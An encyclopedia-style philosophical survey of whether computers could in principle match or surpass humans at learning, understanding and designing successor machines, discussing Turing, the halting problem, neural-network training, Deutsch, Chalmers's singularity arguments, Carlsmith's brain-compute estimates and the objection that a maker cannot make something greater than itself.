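# Whether silicon-based systems can in principle learn, understand and design successors as humans do

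## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

The philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) includes the question of whether machines could match or exceed their makers in general learning, in understanding and in designing still better machines. The question is older than the field's name. The English mathematician Alan Turing asked a version of it in a philosophy journal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Five years later, four researchers proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. As the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), they worked from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also planned to work on machines that improve themselves. Much of the dispute since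 then has been about what is possible "in principle", a phrase people use in different senses.

### Three abilities

A system learns when experience changes it so that it does better at some task, including on new cases. A spam filter that sorts new mail better after a week of corrections learns in this sense, but a thermostat does not. Learning is more general the more kinds of task it covers without anyone rebuilding the system for each.

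Understanding is harder to define, because sceptics hold that a system might give right answers without understanding the subject. Both sides can accept, as a minimum, that a system understands a subject only if it can use its knowledge in unfamiliar cases, by drawing consequences, working out what would happen if something were different, or spotting a bad explanation. A pupil who recites the rule for dividing fractions but cannot work out how many half-litre jugs fill a three-litre pot does not meet this minimum. Proponents may hold that meeting it is enough, while sceptics may also require something further, such as grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they are about.

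A system designs a successor when it makes a substantial share of the choices that a later system's abilities depend on. Human engineers make both small contributions, such as adjusting one setting in the next program, and large ones, such as inventing the method it uses to learn. If each improved system adds to the ability to make the next improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

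"As humans do" could mean by the same process or to the same effect, and here it means to the same effect. Rapaport makes this distinction by asking separately whether a computer could do what human thought does and whether the brain works by computing. The answer to the first question could be yes even if the answer to the second is no, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

### Four senses of "cannot"

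Something is *logically impossible* if supposing it leads to a contradiction. The standard example in computing is a program that determines, for every program, whether that program ever stops. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on AI and law, points out that this task has no solution with or without AI.

Something is *physically impossible* if the laws of nature forbid it. According to present physics, for example, no signal can travel faster than light. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) lists physical impossibility among the limits on any machine, however intelligent, because a machine is a physical device. Something is possible *in principle* if neither logic nor physics rules it out, however much it would cost and whenever it might happen.

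Much that is possible in principle is *unobtainable*, meaning that no feasible search, training or design process would arrive at it. Rapaport's example is perfect chess. A perfect way to play exists, and a program could find it by working through every possible sequence of moves, but that would take more space and time than the universe has. Rapaport concludes that no computer will ever play perfectly. This is a little strong, because it follows only for that method, and nobody has shown that no shorter one exists. Programs already play nearly perfect chess by other methods, so it can be possible to get close to an unobtainable ideal.

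Finally, a thing may simply be *not yet done*. In 1965, when computers played chess badly, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that they would not be able to play it well, roughly because the task was too hard. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The most important case for machine intelligence is a program that exists in principle but that nobody could obtain. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, illustrates this with a table of every possible conversation up to some generous length, say 10²⁰ bits, with the reply that a given person would make at each point. Because the table is finite, a computer could in theory use it to converse exactly like that person, but it would not fit inside the observed universe. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a subtler possibility to Aaronson. An efficient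 program for human conversation might exist, but finding it might take exponential resources, which multiply with each small increase in the size of the problem, so people could never write it. Nobody has proved this. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) raises the related worry that evolution may have coded into human genes something that guides our reasoning, and that a search starting from a short program might be too slow to arrive at intelligence.

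Many disputes come from switching between these senses. Rapaport finds one such switch in arguments that a machine cannot do a job because no known method suffices. This conclusion follows only if there are no other methods to find. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, the same reasoning would have implied that planetary motion could not be explained. Aaronson describes critics who assert that no program could have a mind, whatever it did, but support this by listing things that programs do not do, without asking what would follow if a program did them all.

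The word "impossible" can hide the change of sense. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They mean that nobody can obtain the models needed, not that the workings of a brain would be uncomputable once known. Facts about search and training are therefore relevant to their claim, as they would not be if the claim were that the idea contradicts itself. Proponents also change the sense when they move from "nothing rules it out" to "it is coming". Rapaport avoids this by claiming only that no known logical or mathematical reason stands against success, and he grants that people may never achieve it.

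### What "silicon-based" runs together

The phrase "silicon-based" covers three features of a system. Its material, or substrate, is silicon, whereas ours is living tissue. It works by digital computation, the step-by-step execution of a program. It is also an artefact, made by humans. These features are easy to mistake for a single one because the chips in a data centre have all three.

A system can be artificial, digital or silicon-based without being all three. Turing observed that Charles Babbage planned a digital computer made of wheels and cards in the nineteenth century, and concluded that electricity has no theoretical importance. The same reasoning applies to silicon. Rapaport mentions computing with DNA, and also analog computing, which represents quantities by continuously varying magnitudes instead of digits. Turing also foresaw that biologists might rear a complete person from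 a single skin cell. That person would be artificial in a sense, but Turing thought nobody would call this "constructing a thinking machine", and partly for this reason he allowed only digital computers in his test.

An argument against one of these features may not apply to the others. If digital computation cannot produce some ability, a digital computer built from living cells would lack it too, but an analog silicon device might have it. If intelligence requires living tissue, a program alone cannot produce it, but a manufactured organism might have it. If no maker can make something superior to itself, that organism could not surpass us either, because its material would make no difference.

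### Turing machines and what they cannot do

Arguments about the limits of computation require an exact account of what a computer is. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave one before electronic computers existed. His machine has a tape divided into squares, scans one square at a time, and has a finite number of internal states. At each step, it can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. Its current state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does. Turing's first example starts with a blank tape and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving an empty square after each digit for rough notes.

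| State | Operation | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

Turing then gave a code that turns any such table into a whole number, which has 47 digits for this machine. One machine's rules can therefore be written on another machine's tape as data. He used this to design a single machine, the universal computer, that reads the description of any other machine and computes the same sequence. A phone that can act as a calculator, a chess opponent or a typewriter is an approximation with limited memory. A new computing task needs only a new program, provided the machine has enough speed and storage.

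The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent account of computation. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a mechanical procedure can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a mechanical procedure as one that has finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and could be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is such a procedure, and a Turing machine can do it. The thesis has no proof of the ordinary kind because the notion of a mechanical procedure is informal. It also does not imply that everything in nature or in a mind is mechanical. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a separate, stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

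Some exactly stated tasks are impossible for any Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten and then quits halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes halts only if such a number exists, and no one knows whether one does. A short proof shows that no single program can settle all such cases.

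Suppose that a program H correctly reports, for any program P and any input, whether P halts on that input. We can then use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it runs H to find out whether P halts with its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that P halts, and stops if H reports that P does not halt. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H reports that it halts, and stops if H reports that it does not. H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption, so H cannot exist.

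(Turing's 1936 version concerned whether a machine goes on printing figures for ever.) The result rules out a single program that settles every case. A program or a person can still settle some cases, as anyone can with the countdown.

### How a neural network learns

Engineers build a modern AI system as a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A process called training sets the weights, so engineers do not write out the behaviour rule by rule. A large language model, a network that learns mainly by predicting text, may have many billions of weights.

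For example, a network might have a single weight *w* and turn an input *x* into the output *w* × *x*. The training example has input 2 and right answer 6. With *w* = 1, the output is 2, the error is 4 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. The training program raises *w* by a tenth of the slope's size, from 1 to 2.6, and the output rises to 5.2. The next step brings *w* to 2.92. With further steps *w* approaches 3, a value that no programmer entered.

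With *n* examples, the program tries to make the average error small:

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *f* is the network, each *x* is an input, each *y* is the right answer for that input, and ℓ measures the error on one example. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is the word, or piece of a word, that came next.

Landgrebe and Smith point to two gaps in this procedure. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but the proof does not show that training will find the right weights. And a small average error in training is a guide to later performance only if the later cases come from the same source as the training examples. A change in the source is called a distribution shift. How serious these gaps are is partly a matter of evidence. Neither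 gap takes the network outside Turing's account of computation, because the network runs on a digital computer, and the halting problem is as unsolvable for a trained network as for any other program. In 1950 Turing had already allowed for machines that work even though their builders, who proceeded largely by experiment, cannot satisfactorily describe how.

### Organisation, material and consciousness

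Functionalism is the view that mental abilities depend on how a system's parts are organised and interact, not on what they are made of. Rapaport borrows an illustration from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which visitors from space impress us with their mathematics and poetry but turn out to contain only a mixture of gases. A functionalist would not see this as a reason to deny that they think. Rapaport holds a computational form of the view, on which anything that runs the right algorithms for reasoning really reasons. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He argued that a simulated brain made of beer cans, levers and windmills might seem to understand and still understand nothing, because understanding requires the causal powers of a brain. Rapaport objects that Searle identifies these powers only as the ones that produce understanding. The objection is fair, but it does not show that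 no such powers exist. Even if Searle is right, a machine without them might still outperform people at every task, so his argument challenges the claim that machines can understand far more directly than the claim that they can learn or design.

Intelligence is also distinct from consciousness in the sense of felt experience, such as the feeling of pain. Rapaport follows the philosopher Ned Block in separating felt experience from "access" consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Access consciousness belongs with intelligence, and Rapaport expects computers to be capable of it, but he regards felt experience as the hard case. Hutter considers consciousness philosophically interesting but practically unimportant for AI. Even if he is wrong about its importance, a machine that felt nothing might still design a better machine. The question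 here concerns intelligence, so consciousness matters only where an argument makes understanding or thought depend on felt experience.

The main positions on that question are these:

- Nothing in principle stands in the way, because people are physical systems and a suitable machine could do what they do.
- A maker cannot make something greater than itself.
- Minds outrun computation, since human mathematicians can (on one reading of a theorem of Kurt Gödel's) see truths that no computer can prove.
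- Nobody can obtain a model of human intelligence, by writing one or by training one.
- Intelligence needs a living body that acts in a world and has something at stake there.
- Machines could equal people and exceed them in degree, by being faster or more reliable, but not in kind, by grasping what people never could.

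## The case that nothing in principle stands in the way

Human brains already learn, understand and design machines, and they consist of ordinary matter. The affirmative case builds on this fact. In its strongest form it has three premises:

1. A brain is a finite physical system, and what a person can do depends on its physical workings.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as the purpose requires.
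3. A simulation of a brain's workings, with suitable inputs and outputs, would have the brain's abilities.

If all three are true, a computer could learn, understand and design successors as people do. Opponents have denied each of them.

### The argument from physics

The first premise is the hardest to deny. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that the brain is no exception. Rejecting this means holding that non-physical processes affect the brain, and so what people say and do. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that anything affects the brain in a way that no machine could copy. He does not consider the question entirely settled.

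The second premise is a version of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including anything on which people can experiment. A simulation is perfect if the computer, given matching inputs, produces matching outputs with the same probabilities as the system. The computer must also work "by finite means", which means that at each step only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change can be written down in full.

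Turing's machine does not meet this standard in classical (Newtonian) physics, where a position or a voltage can take any value in a continuous range. Such a range contains more values than there are possible inputs to a Turing machine, so the machine can only approximate a classical system in small steps. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one in which only finitely many states can be told apart.

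There is some evidence that real systems are like this. Deutsch cites a result from black hole physics that a region with surface area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*Għ*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant and *ħ* the reduced Planck constant. A full description of a sphere 20 centimetres across, big enough to hold a brain, would therefore take at most about 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits. This number is finite, which is all the principle requires. But at one atom per bit, storing that many bits would take roughly as many atoms as there are in the stars of a large galaxy. Any program that people could run in practice would have to leave out almost all of this detail.

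The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Deutsch's result concerns what quantum theory allows. He wrote that whether every finite system in nature fits it "must remain open" until physicists better understand the universe's states and dynamics. In a later essay, quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he says that he "proved" the universality of computation in the 1980s. That is fair as a claim about quantum theory but too strong as a claim about nature. The original Church-Turing thesis does not support the principle either, because it concerns what a person can work out with pencil and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some claims now called by that name are at best very distantly related to it.

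*Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) discusses the related claim that no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine. It describes this claim as unproven but the default hypothesis in computer science and physics. The claim is empirical because its truth depends on the laws of nature, so *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats it as a different claim for each physical theory.

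The second premise is a physical claim that evidence could count against. Suppose a new theory of physics implied that some device could solve the halting problem. Deutsch sees nothing contradictory in such a theory, and people could test it. If the device reported that a program never stops, and the program then stopped on an ordinary computer, the theory would be wrong. If the theory survived many tests of this and other kinds, the premise would be in doubt. Roger Penrose suspects that the brain relies on physics that no algorithm can reproduce. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) puts the burden of proof on people who hold such views, since they need a physical process that goes beyond Turing machines and nobody has shown that one exists. It attributes this lack of evidence to the Church-Turing thesis, which is circular because the thesis is what is in dispute. *On the Possibilities of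 Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) recommends staying agnostic, since the failure of one proposed device does not rule out a more ingenious one. It seems reasonable to accept the premise as the best current guess, as people do with other physical principles, without calling it proved.

The chips in a data centre also differ from Deutsch's computer in that they are not quantum computers. They can compute the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, but they may need far longer. *Limits to Computational Acceleration* reports a wide expectation that quantum systems can efficiently compute things that Turing machines cannot. If human thought depended on large-scale quantum computation, a silicon chip might therefore be able to reproduce it in principle but never finish in practice. Deutsch says in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that he and most researchers in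 the field find this an implausible account of what makes the brain special.

Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that an ordinary computer copying a brain only has to match the original to within something like the brain's normal background noise. People already tolerate small changes in how their neurons fire. A cup of coffee causes such changes, for example, without taking away a person's ability to do long division.

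One objection to the third premise is that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing. In Rapaport's example, a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music, even if the music is bad. Learning and designing seem more like writing music than like a storm, because a proof or a blueprint is equally useful whatever produced it. It is harder to show this for understanding, because Searle's objection still applies.

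### Replacing neurons one at a time

It may be easier to accept that a machine could copy a single neuron than a whole brain. Suppose that surgeons replace one of your neurons with a small device that responds to any incoming signals by sending the same signals the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring cells then behave as they did before, and so does the rest of the brain. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third, until none of your living neurons are left. The commands to your muscles have not changed at any step, so you can still play chess, learn Portuguese and design a bridge, now with a brain made entirely of devices.

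Chalmers discusses whether a person would survive such a series of replacements, from a fully biological brain to one that is 1% silicon, and so on until the brain is entirely silicon. The argument about ability is simpler because it does not depend on whether the result would still be the same person. Anyone who thinks human abilities require living tissue has to explain how those abilities could disappear when no replacement changes what the person does. A follower of Searle could consistently answer that understanding fades while behaviour stays the same, but would then have to concede that the machine keeps every ability that shows in behaviour.

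The thought experiment assumes that a neuron contributes to ability only through its effects on other parts of the body, that a device could reproduce these effects, and that small errors would not build up. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected in her commentary that neurons are not fixed components, because they adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation can include this adaptation too, and that the extra detail is a difference in degree. This seems right, but the device would have to be much more than a switch, since it must respond to chemicals as well as electrical signals, form and drop connections, and change with experience. The thought experiment shows that the abilities of the whole brain require nothing else if such a device is possible, but it does not show that the device is possible.

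### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and from evolution

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gives two arguments that people not only can build human-level AI but will do so within centuries unless something stops them.

In one argument, the *emulation argument*, Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI of at least human level. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second step goes beyond Deutsch's principle because it is about what people will be able to do. Chalmers supports it partly by pointing to the steady progress of biology and computing.

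Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus all argued that the mind does not work like an ordinary computer program. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, or a computer at all. If the brain exploits some unusual physical process, engineers could presumably exploit it too. This reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence in general. It does not show that digital intelligence is possible, since the resulting machine might have to be quite different from a silicon chip running a program. Searle and Block argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers replies by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, which leaves open whether the emulation would understand anything.

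Several commentators thought that Chalmers had underestimated the difficulty. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that people would need complete knowledge of themselves before they could design something more intelligent. Chalmers points out that researchers could copy a brain's parts in an emulation without much theory of how they produce thought, then learn the theory by experimenting on the copy. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar in cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers allows most of a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining internal structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are not science, but allowing so much time makes his conclusion less exciting and easier to believe.

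Evolution has no intelligence or foresight, yet it produced human-level intelligence. The *evolutionary argument* is that people, who can plan ahead, should in principle be able to do the same much faster.

But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if it produces intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will see that it succeeded, just as they would if success were common. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that the task is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this objection in their commentary. Chalmers replies that intelligence of a sort evolved separately in octopuses, which is some evidence that more than luck was involved, but he concedes that the evolutionary argument should be secondary to the argument from emulation. The concession seems right, because evolution shows only that intelligence can arise in living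 tissue over hundreds of millions of years, and extending that conclusion to silicon requires the argument from physics in any case.

Deutsch uses evolution differently. In the Oxford Martin School essay he argues that people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, which chimpanzees lack. He infers that the information needed to produce this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so the answer "cannot be all that difficult". The inference is weaker than it looks, because those differences produce the ability only in combination with the DNA the two species share and the cells that read it. Someone who starts with silicon has neither.

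### From human level to beyond it

Chalmers argues that AI would progress beyond human level to AI+, his term for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His argument depends on how people build the first human-level AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, then extending it a little further will produce AI+.

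A method of making intelligent beings is extendible if improving the method can produce more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't make a child more intelligent by getting better at conceiving. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because improving an emulation only makes it more like the original brain, and a perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Learning methods are extendible. If a network reaches human level after training, its makers can try a better learning procedure, more examples or longer training. Chalmers expects that direct programming and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones multiply, are extendible too.

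Parents and schools can improve their methods, so raising a child might seem to be an exception. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience told Chalmers that what holds for designing artificial systems may also hold for teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of the argument that machines will design ever better machines. If we could train a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, the superteacher could train still better teachers, since training teachers is part of teaching, and there would be a "teaching explosion". In his 2012 reply, Chalmers doubts that ordinary training extends that far, because the capacity of the human brain limits what teaching can add. A designer of AI can change the learning system itself as well as how it is trained.

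Emulation is Chalmers's best argument that people can build human-level AI, but it is also his example of a method that does not lead beyond that level. He answers that emulation would help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, put many of them to work together, or modify them and study the effects. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about research and no longer follows from the definition of an extendible method. An opponent could also argue that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible, or the highest that humans can create. Chalmers finds both unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped exactly at the highest possible level.

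The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one that computes more than a Turing machine can. Chalmers replied that greater intelligence does not require a more powerful class of computation. If people are equivalent to Turing machines, then so are mice, yet Einstein was far more intelligent than a mouse. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein's intelligence is the most a system in that class can reach.

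Chalmers's last step goes from AI+ to what he calls AI++, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It relies on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one that designed it, capability grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

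The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the possibility that successive improvements could shrink toward nothing. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as being at least a fixed size. That meets the formal objection but leaves open whether real systems could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers acknowledges that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and he was disappointed that no commentator examined the proportionality thesis in detail. The step to AI+ does not need the thesis, since it requires only one modest improvement on human level.

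All of these conclusions hold only "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that destroyed the chip factories, a law against building such machines, and a machine's own reluctance to create a rival. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely defeater. If people never had the ability, that would refute his conclusion rather than count as a defeater. A broader definition, covering anything that stops such systems from being created, would make the conclusion trivial.

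### How much computing a brain does

The argument from physics holds as long as the amount of computing required is finite. Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication.

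Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks. These suggested between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and derived an upper bound from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically needed to process information. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

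The first two machines in this table are Carlsmith's examples from 2020. The third is an imaginary cluster of 100,000 of the same V100 chips. It would be less powerful than the largest AI clusters of 2026, which have more and faster chips.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One V100 chip (about $10,000) | 10¹⁴ | one tenth |
| Fugaku supercomputer (about $1 billion) | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 400 times |
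| Cluster of 100,000 V100 chips | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times |

The cluster does enough arithmetic for 10,000 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, but only enough for a hundredth of one on his cautious estimate of 10²¹. Both comparisons cover only arithmetic, and Carlsmith stresses that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough ways to move data around.

The comparison also doesn't help designers choose which program to run. Suppose that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough and that the cluster runs 10,000 candidate programs at once, giving each 20 years of experience to see whether it becomes intelligent. If the designers face only 40 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination works, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Testing them all would take about two billion years. Nobody would search this way, and training by following the slope of the error avoids trying every combination.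 But the speed of the search then depends on the method, and counting the brain's operations can't establish whether a good method exists. Training can also take far more computation than running the finished program. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

### Possibility, route and date

If the three premises hold, neither logic nor physics rules out a machine that does everything a brain does, and the premises don't rule out machines that do more. Landgrebe and Smith's objection to arguments from universal computation concerns a separate question, whether we could obtain such a machine.

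The premises also don't specify how such a system would be built. In 2010 Chalmers listed emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and doubted only direct programming. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not building fast enough hardware, and that the field's record of failed predictions was a reason for caution.

The arguments that human-level AI is possible in principle do not establish when it will arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. The statistician I. J. Good had expected a machine far beyond human level by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human level by 2030. Deutsch, who firmly believes that such machines are possible, wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress towards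 them in six decades, and that it might be missing only a single idea.

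## The argument that a maker cannot make something greater than itself

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to something beyond it assumes that intelligent beings can design others more intelligent than themselves. An old argument against this is that a designer can put into a machine only what the designer already has, so the machine can at best equal its maker. René Descartes gave the argument a general form in the seventeenth century, and more recent writers have tried to support it with the theory of computation.

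### How much a cause must contain

In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes held that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. For example, only something that contains everything in a stone, in the same or a higher form, can produce that stone. He used this principle to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, and he thought that a finite mind had too little reality to be the source of that idea.

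Descartes recognised only a few degrees of reality. In his view, God has more reality than any finite thing, and a finite thing, such as a mind or a stone, has more than its properties, such as its shape. A machine and its maker are both finite, so neither obviously has more reality than the other. To conclude that a machine cannot surpass its maker, we have to replace "reality" with "intelligence" in the principle, and it is far from clear that the new principle is true. The same principle about temperature is false, since rubbing two cold sticks together can start a fire.

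Critics put a similar case to Descartes. People at the time believed that sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, could generate flies and plants. Descartes replied that animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or that, if they do, sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause. This reply makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the critic has overlooked part of the cause. But it also makes the principle a much weaker objection to AI. An engineer is never the whole cause of a machine. The cause of a trained network also includes its data, many hours of computation and the discoveries of people the engineer never met. Even if the network contains no more than its whole cause, it might still surpass the engineer.

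### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In her 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Later writers have extended her claim about this one machine to computers in general.

Turing discussed the objection in 1950. He first took it to mean that a machine can never surprise us, and answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry. He expected critics to reply that such surprises come from the person. But he thought the objection appealed to people because they wrongly assumed that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. Someone can know what a prime number is without knowing that the ten-thousandth prime is 104,729. A program that works this out gives its author new knowledge,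 even though the author's instructions determined the answer.

Turing's other reply was to propose a machine that learns. People could write a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. Lovelace's description fits such a machine badly, because it would eventually do things its makers did not know how to order it to do.

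Turing also compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows. He suggested that most human minds respond to a new idea with, on average, less than one idea of their own, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could belong to the second group. He meant the comparison as an illustration and did not claim that it proved anything.

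Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that surprising people is different from originating something. A rainbow may surprise us without originating anything, and a friend may prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that we had not anticipated. Delacroix answers that a mother often cannot anticipate what her toddler will do, yet nobody concludes that the toddler is original. In her view, a person who originates something must understand other people's expectations well enough to challenge them while remaining intelligible.

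She applies this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the value of move 37 in one of its 2016 games, and the move led experts to reconsider their understanding of Go. Delacroix says the move originated nothing. In her view, it was one of a vast number of legal moves, and the experts supplied the originality by seeing what it implied.

However, a human champion's best move is also one of the legal moves, and it too needs other players to see its importance. So the difference must lie in the effort behind the move. Delacroix says that originality depends on an endeavour and not on its success, and she may well be right about what "originate" means. But AlphaGo could still beat the people who built it. Her conclusion is also about the systems of 2021, which she judged to be far from having the necessary ability to interpret a culture. It does not imply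 that no machine could have that ability, and a machine without it might still exceed its makers at many other things.

### Ewert's argument from the halting problem

In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in *Minding the Brain* (2023), the programmer Winston Ewert defends a much stronger claim. Ewert calls a program that settles some cases of the halting problem a partial halting detector. A detector is accurate if its verdicts are never wrong, even if it often answers "don't know". One accurate detector can naturally be called more powerful than another if it settles every case the other does and some that the other doesn't.

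Ewert connects these detectors to intelligence by holding, as Intelligent Design the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026) summarises it, that any cognitive task can be put as a version of the halting problem. For example, we can ask whether White can force a win from some position in chess by asking about a program that stops if it finds such a win and otherwise runs forever. The argument then goes as follows:

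1. Cognitive ability is, or at least depends on, the ability to settle halting questions.
2. The only way to obtain an accurate partial halting detector is to use a more powerful one.
3. People therefore can make only systems with less cognitive ability than their own.

Ewert further concludes that a machine cannot design a slightly better machine, so no series of improving machines can begin. He also concludes that the human mind must come from something with greater powers of detection. He thinks this chain cannot go back forever, so it must end in an intelligence that is not computational and not limited by the halting problem.

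Penrose uses similar mathematics to argue that human thought is not computation. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, Ewert believes that it is, and he acknowledges that his inference from the halting problem to the claim that an algorithm can produce only lesser algorithms is new. That inference, premise 2, needs its own argument. The halting theorem shows that no program can settle every case, but it does not show that a program that settles a hundred cases cannot produce one that settles a hundred and one.

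Premise 2 seems false even for the simplest way of making a detector, copying one. The copy is as powerful as the original, and copying a file requires no insight into halting. Ewert could reply that copying a detector is not devising one, so a better test would be a maker that starts with no verdicts to copy.

### A program that improves on itself by running

There are 16,777,216 different Turing machines with three states and two symbols, a blank and a mark, if the rules can also make the machine stop. Each machine starts on an empty tape.

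A short program, S, runs every machine for one step, then every machine for a second step, and so on. If S ran the machines one after another, it would get stuck on the first one that never stopped. Whenever a machine stops, S adds it to a list. After each round, S prints a new program that contains the list so far. The new program outputs "halts" for any machine on the list and "don't know" for the rest.

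Every program that S prints is an accurate partial halting detector, because S has seen each listed machine stop. The later ones are also more powerful. Mathematicians have proved how long the longest-running machine of each size takes to stop, leaving aside those that never do:

| States | Possible machines | Steps in the longest run that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 21 |
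| 4 | 25.6 billion | 107 |
| 5 | 63 trillion | 47,176,870 |

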